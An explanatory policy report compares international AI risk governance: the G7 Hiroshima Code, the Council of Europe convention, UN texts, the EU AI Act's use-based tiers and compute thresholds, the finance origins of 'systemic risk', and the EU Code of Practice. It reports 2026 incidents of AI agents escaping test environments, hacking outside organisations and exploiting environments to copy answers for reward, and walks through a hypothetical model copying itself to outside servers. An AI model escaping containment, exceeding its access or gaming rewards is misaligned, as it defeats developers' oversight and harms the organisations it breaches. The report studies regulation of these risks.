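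8. Prioritise research on reducing risks.
9. Prioritise AI systems that address great challenges such as climate change, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage data quality, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The ninth action encourages developers to build more, and most of the others describe how to build carefully. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can copy itself to an outside server. Under the first action it should mitigate the danger, and the third and fourth suggest that it publish and share what it found. If every fix fails, none of the eleven actions covers what the company should do next. The companies that made pledges at the 2024 Seoul summit addressed that situation more directly.

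In a stronger passage in the preamble, however, the G7 governments tell organisations not to build or release advanced systems in ways that damage democracy, do particular harm to people or groups, help terrorists or criminals, or "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". They call such conduct "not acceptable". On its face, this passage would cover the self-copying model, and unlike the AI Act's list of banned practices, it applies to development as well as release.

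The passage is hard to use, though, because the governments do not explain how large a "substantial" risk is or who decides. The first action has a different standard, that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", and a developer could argue that a substantial risk is reasonable if the benefits are large. The sentence also condemns *ways* of developing AI, so a company could read it as a reason to change its method and carry on.

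### Where the Code's wording came from

The G7 governments state that the Code builds on the OECD Principles, and its text supports this. The Code takes its standard of unreasonable risk from the OECD and repeats, almost word for word, the OECD's request for traceability in relation to datasets, processes and decisions.

The list of dangers has another source, the commitments that seven American companies made at the White House in July 2023. Under the Code's first action, developers should pay attention to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, control of physical systems and models that copy themselves. The companies had accepted a very similar list. On cyber capabilities, both documents contain the words "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications", which two sets of drafters are unlikely to have written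 independently. Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* also states that the Code builds on the White House commitments. Inflection was one of the seven companies, so it had an interest in saying this, but the matching text supports its claim.

The part of the Code closest to catastrophic risk thus came from promises the White House had negotiated with developers, not from the AI Act or NIST's framework. The Act's original proposal had no rules for such models, and NIST's framework contains no comparable list.

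The EU may have influenced other parts of the Code. It took part in the negotiations, and the Code refers several times to "placement on the market", an expression typical of EU product law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, describe the whole Hiroshima package as a sign of international alignment. "Alignment" is probably the right word for this part of the text, because no published drafting history shows who proposed the expression.

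### What companies report

The G7 promised to find ways to hold developers accountable and assigned the OECD to run a reporting framework, which began operating in February 2025. Developers fill in a questionnaire on how they follow the Code, and the OECD publishes their answers. In the first round, in April 2025, 19 organisations responded, and 31 had responded to the second version by October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Seven of the respondents were Japanese companies both times, so the increase came entirely from other organisations.

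The first version of the questionnaire opened by asking how each organisation defines and classifies risks, including "unreasonable" ones. The G7 was therefore asking companies to interpret a standard it had taken from the OECD. The OECD's first analysis of the answers, in September 2025, found that developers used a wide range of methods to identify and test for risks, and that tools for marking AI-generated content were still uncommon outside the largest firms.

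These reports make it easier to compare companies, and outsiders can see when a company skips a question that its rivals answer. They are much weaker evidence that companies restrain themselves. Each developer describes its own practices and chooses the examples, so readers learn that it has a procedure for reviewing releases, but often not whether it has ever held one back as a result. Thirty-one is also a small number for a code open to companies, universities and public bodies around the world.

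### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention is the first AI treaty meant to bind states legally. The Council's committee of experts finished a feasibility study in December 2020, four months before the AI Act proposal. Negotiations on the convention then overlapped with those on the Act. The European Commission represented the EU, and the United States, Canada, Japan and other non-members of the Council also took part. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

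Under Article 1, measures must be "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and probability of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 requires each state to adopt measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating such risks. These measures must continue throughout a system's life and include documentation, monitoring and, where appropriate, testing before first use. They should also take account of the people whose rights are at stake.

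The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists the texts that the negotiators took into account. They include the OECD Recommendation, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, the Hiroshima Code and the AI Act, but not the NIST framework. The negotiators also drew on political statements such as the Bletchley Declaration. Von der Leyen's remark therefore has some basis, but the AI Act was one source among several.

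The treaty's drafts suggest that its negotiators did not simply copy the EU's approach. The first public draft, from June 2022, included levels of risk. It singled out systems with significant risks, provided for a full or partial ban on those with unacceptable risks when no other measure would help, and included outright bans on certain systems. The negotiators removed these levels early on. By July 2023 they had also dropped wording that would have applied the treaty directly to private companies. Some commentators blame the United States for weakening the text, but the committee kept governments' positions confidential, so outsiders cannot establish why it changed.

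The final version of the treaty allows for both the EU and US approaches. According to its explanatory report, a state may assess risk at the level of regulation, by laying down categories in law, or at the level of operations, by having organisations assess their own systems. The AI Act matches the first description fairly well, and the NIST framework matches the second. The treaty is therefore hard to describe as an export of either approach.

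The Council of Europe convention is not necessarily weaker for lacking risk tiers, because the AI Act lets providers take some systems out of its high-risk tier and the convention's general principles have no similar exemption. But each state decides what measures the principles require, and existing law or administrative guidance may be enough. The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It would therefore not cover most decisions about whether to train or finish a dangerous model.

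Article 16 requires each state to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" for uses of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The duty is only to consider such measures. The explanatory report recommends them only for unacceptable risks, suggests checking first whether mitigation is available, and calls for regular reviews so that a state can lift a ban once the risk has fallen.

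The treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. Because the EU is not a Council of Europe member, the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from members.

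The convention's parties have made different choices about companies. The EU declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private actors through the AI Act. Norway will also apply the principles to private actors, while Ukraine has reserved the right to use other measures.

### The United Nations

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI in general, without a vote in March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution is non-binding and covers only civilian uses. Governments used it to encourage testing before deployment and the monitoring and management of risks, in terms close to those of the Hiroshima Code. American diplomats worked on both texts, so borrowing is plausible, but no published account describes it.

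One paragraph goes further and calls on states and others to refrain from using, or to stop using, AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose "undue risks" to people's rights. Almost every government has thus endorsed some restraint on uses of AI that violate rights, though not on models that are dangerous in themselves.

The language of risk became somewhat less dominant as more countries joined the discussion. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which the General Assembly had created by consensus. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. The UN's page for the event, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, gives AI's benefits and dangers equal weight: "Its opportunities are real. So are its risks."

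The post finds little agreement on principles among the participants. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law, but the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. The speakers also offered little on where states might stop AI development from endangering peace. They shared an interest in access to the technology and in the capacity to govern it. For a government whose citizens can barely use advanced AI, the risk of being left out may well seem more pressing than the risks on the G7's list. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

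### The G7 returns to the subject

The G7 took up frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, several times in 2026. Its digital ministers issued a declaration on digital technology in Paris in May (G7, 2026). In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his G7 counterparts about an AI safety organisation (BNN Bloomberg, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026).

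The ministers met again online on 20 October, and the French chair issued a statement. According to 春夏冬, the statement divides the risks of frontier models into two groups. The first is cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious people for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers discussed how developers could identify, evaluate and mitigate these risks at every stage, including before a model reaches the market. These steps are almost identical to the first action in the Hiroshima Code from three years earlier.

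The ministers considered creating a dedicated high-level group for coordination but preferred to use existing bodies, including the OECD's working party on AI governance and the Hiroshima reporting framework. According to the report, they discussed cross-border management rather than the halt to development that Japan's Communist Party had been demanding. Seven governments and the EU had now named loss of control as a concern, but they still responded with a programme of assessment and mitigation. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed in November.

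### Documented borrowing and parallel wording

The table lists the key phrases by date. A link counts as documented if the drafters named the earlier text or the wording is too distinctive to be a coincidence.

| Date | Text | Wording on risk | Documented links to earlier texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Canada's directive | Four impact levels | None |
| May 2019 | OECD Recommendation | "systematic risk management approach" | OECD standards on digital security |
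| October 2019 | German Data Ethics Commission | Five levels, up to "untenable" harm | None |
| April 2021 | AI Act proposal | "risk-based approach" | The white paper of 2020, which describes the German pyramid |
| December 2022 | EU-U.S. TTC roadmap | "map, measure, manage, and govern AI risks" | OECD Recommendation, NIST's draft, AI Act proposal |
| October 2023 | G7 Code | "identify, evaluate, and mitigate risks across the AI lifecycle" | OECD Recommendation, White House commitments |
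| March 2024 | UN resolution 78/265 | "undue risks" | None on risk management |
| May 2024 | Council of Europe convention | "graduated and differentiated" measures | OECD definition; the Code and the AI Act as texts considered |
| October 2026 | G7 chair's statement | Identify, evaluate and mitigate risks at all stages | Hiroshima Process |

The OECD appears in the last column more often than the EU or NIST. Most of the governments that negotiated the later texts are OECD members and had already accepted its wording, so it was the easiest place to look for a compromise.

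Several other similarities are parallels with no documented borrowing. The Council of Europe's explanatory report names duration and reversibility as factors in judging a risk, and Canada's impact levels depend on the same two factors. Canada took part in the negotiations, but no public document shows that it suggested them. The convention pairs severity with probability, as the AI Act's definition of risk does, but engineers and insurers had already used that pair for decades. Because the negotiations were confidential, some borrowing has probably left no public record.

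The EU's legal tiers with a ban at the top, the most distinctive part of its scheme, did not spread to these texts. The OECD, the G7 and the UN never adopted tiers, and the Council of Europe's negotiators deleted theirs. They kept the management cycle, which commits a government to much less. The EU's influence may grow through practice instead, since the EU is the only party that has ratified the Council of Europe's convention and has chosen to apply it through the AI Act.

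## Can tiers based on use cover general-purpose models?

The EU kept the legal tiers that the Council of Europe's negotiators deleted, and it sorts AI systems into them mainly by intended purpose. This works well for software that does one job, but a general-purpose AI model can perform many tasks and go into many products, so it has no single purpose. Its developer also could not list the foreseeable risks of every use, as Article 9 requires for high-risk systems, because customers keep finding new uses.

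The Act also distinguishes a model, the trained network, from a system, the product built around it, and its tiers apply only to systems. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) describes this distinction as one of two dimensions of the law, the other being whether the purpose is general or specific.

### One model in three products

Suppose a developer trains a model that writes fluently, summarises documents and is very good at finding security holes in software. Three companies build products on it.

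| Product | Tier | Reason | What the product can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service chatbot | Transparency | It talks to people, who should know it is an AI | A chat window |
| Hiring tool that ranks applicants | High risk | Annex III lists recruitment | A database of CVs |
| Autonomous coding agent | Minimal risk, in most cases | Annex III does not list software development | Source code, passwords and the internet |

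The model is equally good at finding security holes in all three products. The coding agent has the best opportunity to exploit them but is subject to the fewest duties. It moves up a tier if it starts writing to strangers. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Commission's July 2026 guidelines require such an agent to disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. These disclosures do not prevent the agent from breaking into a system.

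A general assistant that its provider sells for any office task is even harder to place in a tier. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) finds that the Commission's draft effectively presumes such a product to be high-risk, unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes high-risk uses. Two companies selling the same assistant could therefore face very different duties if they describe its uses differently.

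Even if the provider excludes hiring as a use, a recruiter can paste 300 CVs into the assistant and ask for the best five. DLA Piper notes that a user who directs a system to a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's obligations. The recruiter would then have to manage the risks of a model it cannot retrain and whose training data it has never seen.

### How models got their own rules

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained no rules for general-purpose models. In December 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted a position that would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the details to follow. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the week before. By June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted its position, ChatGPT had made general-purpose models a political issue, and Parliament wanted their developers to have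 duties regardless of how the models were used.

France, Germany and Italy resisted in the final negotiations that autumn. In a joint paper of November 2023, they argued that the risk lies in applications of AI rather than in the technology, and proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. But the argument also followed from the Act's design, because a law that ties risk to use has little reason to regulate a model before anyone uses it.

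In December 2023, the negotiators compromised by keeping the tiers for systems and adding a separate chapter for general-purpose models. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) summarises the result as a law that regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

Article 53 requires the provider of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Articles 51 and 52 single out models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models, and Article 55 obliges their providers to do four more things:

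- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and attack

A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details of Article 55. The article itself does not repeat Article 9's requirement that the residual risk be acceptable, so it does not specify when a provider must hold a model back. The Commission can intervene instead, and its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

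### The arithmetic of the threshold

Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, but its developer has to reserve computing power in advance. *Article 51*, on the AI Act Service Desk, therefore presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so systemic risk, if its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers).

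The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation for many large language models:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Meta has published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

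6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the threshold. The 70-billion-parameter version, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, comes to 6.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

The Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the model will pass the threshold. A provider can then argue that its model is not among the most capable. It cannot cite its safeguards to avoid the classification, because the Commission treats them as part of managing the risk, not as evidence that the risk is absent. These duties depend on what the model can do, regardless of how the provider intends to use it, which is unusual for the Act.

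### Where compute misleads

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Its guidelines use a lower figure, 10^23 operations, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. In the guidelines' examples, a model with 600 million parameters exceeds this figure while one with 3.8 billion does not, because the smaller model was trained on eleven times as many tokens.

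Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates a bigger gap. The guidelines leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. A trillion of those tokens are private text that the company generated with someone else's 400-billion-parameter model. It has to count the compute used to generate that text, which is about two operations per parameter per token, or 0.8 × 10^24 in all. The total is about a quarter of the threshold, although the new model may have gained much of the larger one's ability.

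Training compute also excludes the computing a model does after training. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better with more time. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model rivalled OpenAI's o1 in mathematics. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model that uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training the base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The reinforcement learning that turned the base model into R1 would add to the count, but the computing R1 does for each answer would not.

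Another company can also modify a model after release. As a guide, the Commission holds the modifier responsible as a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, more than the threshold for a new model. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as forward-looking. The figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still act on a modification that used little compute but greatly increased the risk.

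The threshold also becomes less effective as developers learn to achieve similar performance with less compute. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and described its performance as similar to that of the 405-billion-parameter model it had released five months earlier. Llama 3.3 needed roughly a sixth of the compute and fell below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more models like it, but also many harmless ones. The Commission also defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, so a model that could help someone build a weapon could fall outside the definition when a better one appears, even though it is no less dangerous.

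Some models fall outside the guidelines' criteria because they don't generate language, or images or video from text. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a biology model that could make bioweapons easier to develop, and concludes that the current rules do not seem to allow the Commission to classify the model as a systemic risk. The paper attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and the Commission's narrow reading of them.

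The law offers some protection against these errors because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) acknowledges that such a model may pose systemic risks through its reach or through scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. But the Commission first has to learn of the model, whereas the compute rule requires the developer to report it. The developer's estimate may be off by 30 percent, so a company could report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was above 10^25. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims.

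The Commission must update the threshold when technology requires it. An internal note from early 2026 prioritized reviewing the threshold that year and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026.

### Harm before there is a product

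Tiers based on use can classify a system only once someone offers it for a purpose, but incidents can happen before then. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, describes two from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

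OpenAI traced part of the problem to training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found that during one run its agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment when their proper tools failed. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but it exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for success. The agents learned this behavior before any customer had chosen a use for them.

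The separate rules for models come closer to covering such cases, but their reach is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, a model's lifecycle starts at the main training run, and providers should assess systemic risk from then on. The guidelines also count some internal use as placing a model on the market, if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that answers a company's customers would qualify, but one that only helps the company's researchers build its successor might not, although it could have access to far more sensitive systems. The guidelines are not binding, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute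 whether the Act covers the two incidents.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It first used them that month, when it demanded information from leading developers, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Uuk notes that by late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Both companies have a strong reason to answer because they sell models in Europe. The Act would probably not cover a laboratory that trained a dangerous model until the laboratory began selling there.

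### The case for sorting by use

Most of the harm AI does to people today comes from particular uses, and the tiers cover many of them. A compute threshold would not catch a small hiring tool that discriminates against women. Testing a model's general capabilities would not reveal this either, because the bias depends on the employer's data and how recruiters use the tool's scores.

This is a good reason to keep the tiers, but not to rely on them alone. France, Germany and Italy were right that many risks lie in applications. A model can unfairly reject a job applicant only if someone uses it for hiring. But the attack on Hugging Face required only a capable agent and a way out of the test. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) distinguishes calculable risk from deep uncertainty, and sorting by use helps least with technologies that present deep uncertainty.

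### Other ways to draw the tiers

Regulators could rely on capability directly, since Article 51 already makes it the legal test and uses compute only as the basis for a presumption. They might test, for example, whether a model can break into well-defended software without help. That would catch a distilled model that has this ability but falls below the compute threshold. But developers can run the test only after they have built a model, and a poor score may mean that the testers did not try hard enough.

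A tier could instead apply to the developer. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and suggested spending on AI research as one possible trigger. The duties would cover everything a large laboratory does, including training and internal use. California's 2025 law SB 53 combines a model threshold with a developer threshold. Its strictest duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The weakness of developer-based tiers is that a small firm can modify or distil a powerful model and stay exempt.

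Tiers based on deployment would depend on how many people a system reaches and what it may do without approval. The EU already considers reach when designating models, and presumes that a model has a high impact on its market once 10,000 registered business users there have access. Deployment tiers could put the coding agent above the chatbot because the agent holds passwords and can run commands. But companies can change these permissions in minutes, and the tiers would again miss a model in training unless they counted the developer's own tests as deployment. Duties on the developer fit the incidents of 2026 best, because OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the tests and could have stopped them, though the hiring tool still needs a rule about hiring.

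## What was taken from finance when models were given "systemic risk"?

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The term comes from bank regulation, where it means the risk that one failure spreads through the whole system. The EU adopted only part of what financial regulators had developed around the idea.

### Systemic risk in finance

Banks lend to each other, so one bank can fail because of another's mistakes. Economists call the spread of trouble between banks contagion. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B €8 billion and cannot repay it after its mortgage loans go bad. Bank B has only €6 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, so it fails too and puts its own lenders in danger. Customers of a healthy third bank may then withdraw their savings because they cannot tell which banks are exposed.

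In April 2009, during the financial crisis, the G20 leaders asked for guidelines on identifying institutions whose failure could spread to others. Staff at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, wrote the response. *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that results from damage to all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. Each bank weighs its own risks against its own returns, but has little reason to count the losses its failure would impose on everyone else.

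The guidance uses three main criteria. Size is the volume of services an institution provides. Substitutability is how easily others could take over those services. A clearing house that settles most of a market's trades, for example, is hard to replace. Interconnectedness is how far trouble at one institution makes trouble at others more likely. The IMF, BIS and FSB warned against drawing a sharp line between systemic and harmless institutions, because small banks can matter if they all fail at once, a bank's importance changes with the economy, and firms may game criteria that are too specific.

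Even so, the FSB has published a yearly list of global systemically important banks since 2011, based on the three criteria plus complexity and cross-border activity. A bank on the list must hold extra capital, between 1 and 3.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets. In the example, another €3 billion would have saved Bank B. Each listed bank also prepares a resolution plan, which explains how authorities could wind the bank down while payments and deposits keep working. The IMF (2010) cautioned that such surcharges require a practical way to measure interconnectedness and could rise in a downturn.

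### From banks to platforms to models

The EU brought the term "systemic risk" into digital law with the Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess and reduce systemic risks. The DSA lists four groups of these risks but gives no general definition: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being.

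Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) compares this definition with the DSA and financial law.

| Element | Finance | DSA | AI Act, Article 3(65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | Damage to all or part of the financial system | The design, operation or use of a very large platform | The "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models |
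| What it harms | The real economy | Rights, elections, public health and other listed interests | The EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society |
| How it spreads | Between institutions and markets | Among users | From a model into the products built on it |
| Who has extra duties | Banks with high scores for systemic importance | Platforms above the user threshold | Providers of models above the compute threshold, or that the Commission designates |

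The AI Act requires a systemic risk to be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues reluctantly conclude that this means the most advanced models must make the risk significantly greater than less advanced ones do. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good at writing fraudulent emails, but only the new one can guide a beginner through making a pathogen. Under this reading, only the pathogen risk is systemic, even if the fraud costs millions of people money. Hacker and colleagues consider this a conceptual error, because systemic risk in finance depends on interactions between institutions rather than on how advanced any one of them is. They would keep strict duties for a small group of models if lawmakers wish, but without implying that other models pose no systemic risk.

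They also criticise the reference to the EU market, because mass discrimination can violate people's dignity without affecting any economic indicator. They favour a broad reading in which the market includes the rights that EU law protects.

### Harm from a single model

The financial term suits some AI dangers well. If thousands of companies build on one model and it develops a fault, they all have the same problem at once. Hacker and colleagues call this a single-model systemic risk and compare it to a monoculture. An outage of a popular model is close to the financial definition but probably falls outside the AI Act's. A less advanced model with as many customers would cause the same disruption.

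A model that helps someone make a biological weapon poses a different kind of danger from a failing bank, because it would do harm by working well for the wrong person. This harm doesn't require a chain of failing institutions. Systemic risk in finance doesn't strictly require one either, since the G20 countries also counted direct, widespread distress, but it does require the disruption of a service that people need. "Catastrophic risk" would be a plainer term for the weapon danger. Loss of control falls between the two, because a model that copies itself from one network to another resembles financial contagion, although the spread starts with a single developer.

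### What the EU took and what it left

The EU borrowed the practice of singling out a few large companies from financial regulation. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety rules assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The EU also requires something like a stress test. Bank supervisors simulate a deep recession and check how much capital each bank would have left, while model evaluators try to make a model do something dangerous. But the developer largely designs the tests of its own model, whereas supervisors write the scenarios for the banks.

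The Act has no equivalent of financial buffers. Capital absorbs a loss after something has gone wrong, but no such reserve can absorb the escape of a model. The Act also has no equivalent of resolution. The Commission can order a model's recall, but no one has to plan in advance how a hospital or bank that depends on it would keep working.

Perhaps the most important omission is the supervision of links between firms. Suppose two investment companies use trading agents from different developers, and both agents react to bad news by selling the same shares because they learned from similar data. Each developer could test its own model thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The Code of Practice that accompanies the Act mentions collusion and interactions between models as possible sources of risk, but it treats cascading harm, the core of the financial concept, as a contributing characteristic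 of systemic risk rather than an essential one.

### The Code's route to a decision

The Commission published the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. That chapter, available in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out when a developer must hold a model back, which Article 55 of the Act does not.

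A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will judge and reduce systemic risks. For each model it then identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. Four "specified" risks are always on the list:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
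- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues still see a gap, because a company can concentrate on the four named dangers and give discrimination little attention. They describe the list of four as a compromise between negotiators who feared extreme risks and those more concerned with present harms.

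For each specified risk, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. The company writes these tiers itself, unlike the Act's legal tiers. They must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the model's current level. The company then adds a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that might fail. Under Measure 4.2, it may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If it does not find them acceptable, or can foresee that it soon won't, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

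### Loss of control, step by step

Suppose a developer has a new model that can write and run software for days without help. The developer imagines how it could lose control of the model, for example if the model copied itself to an outside server while looking for more computing power. It defines a tier for this risk, which a model reaches if it copies itself in 20 of 100 attempts on a test network. As a safety margin, the developer decides to treat a model as having reached the tier at 10 successful attempts.

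The company's own testers record 4 successes, and an outside team with better tools records 13. The Code also requires independent evaluators, unless the company cannot find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Evaluators should have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and should guard against the model deliberately doing badly. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of enough time for most tests.

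The developer now has to treat the model as having reached the tier. Its framework allows such a model only with a sealed network and a second monitoring system, so the developer pauses the release to build both. The evaluators attack these safeguards for another month, and the model never escapes. The developer judges the risk acceptable and launches the model seven weeks late. If the safeguards had failed, it would have had to keep working on them or give up the launch. The G7's Hiroshima Code had no provision for a self-copying model that nobody can make safe, whereas a signatory of the EU Code has promised not to proceed with one.

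By the time a model launches, the company should normally have given a report justifying the launch to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report also states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold and includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. If the model later copies itself out of the company's systems, the company must send a first incident report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

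This is a real commitment to restraint, but the company chose the figures of 20 and 10 itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk. They have to fix the criteria in advance, but can revise the framework later if they record how and why. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) considers it useful to name an unacceptable level because doing so forces people to decide how much risk they will accept. That is fair, but here those people work for the company that wants to release the model.

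The Code limits this freedom. The criteria must be "appropriate", and the company has to justify them to the AI Office, which could object. The executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development, and a board committee should oversee the process. Banks similarly separate those who take risks from those who check them. The Code also recognises the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess, which brings it closer to Corry's idea of riskification than most of the texts Kaminski examined.

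### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it accepted the promise not to proceed but rejected the copyright and transparency chapters.

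Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must demonstrate compliance by other means. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

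### What the AI Office has done

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and order corrections. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The chairs of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the AI safety unit.

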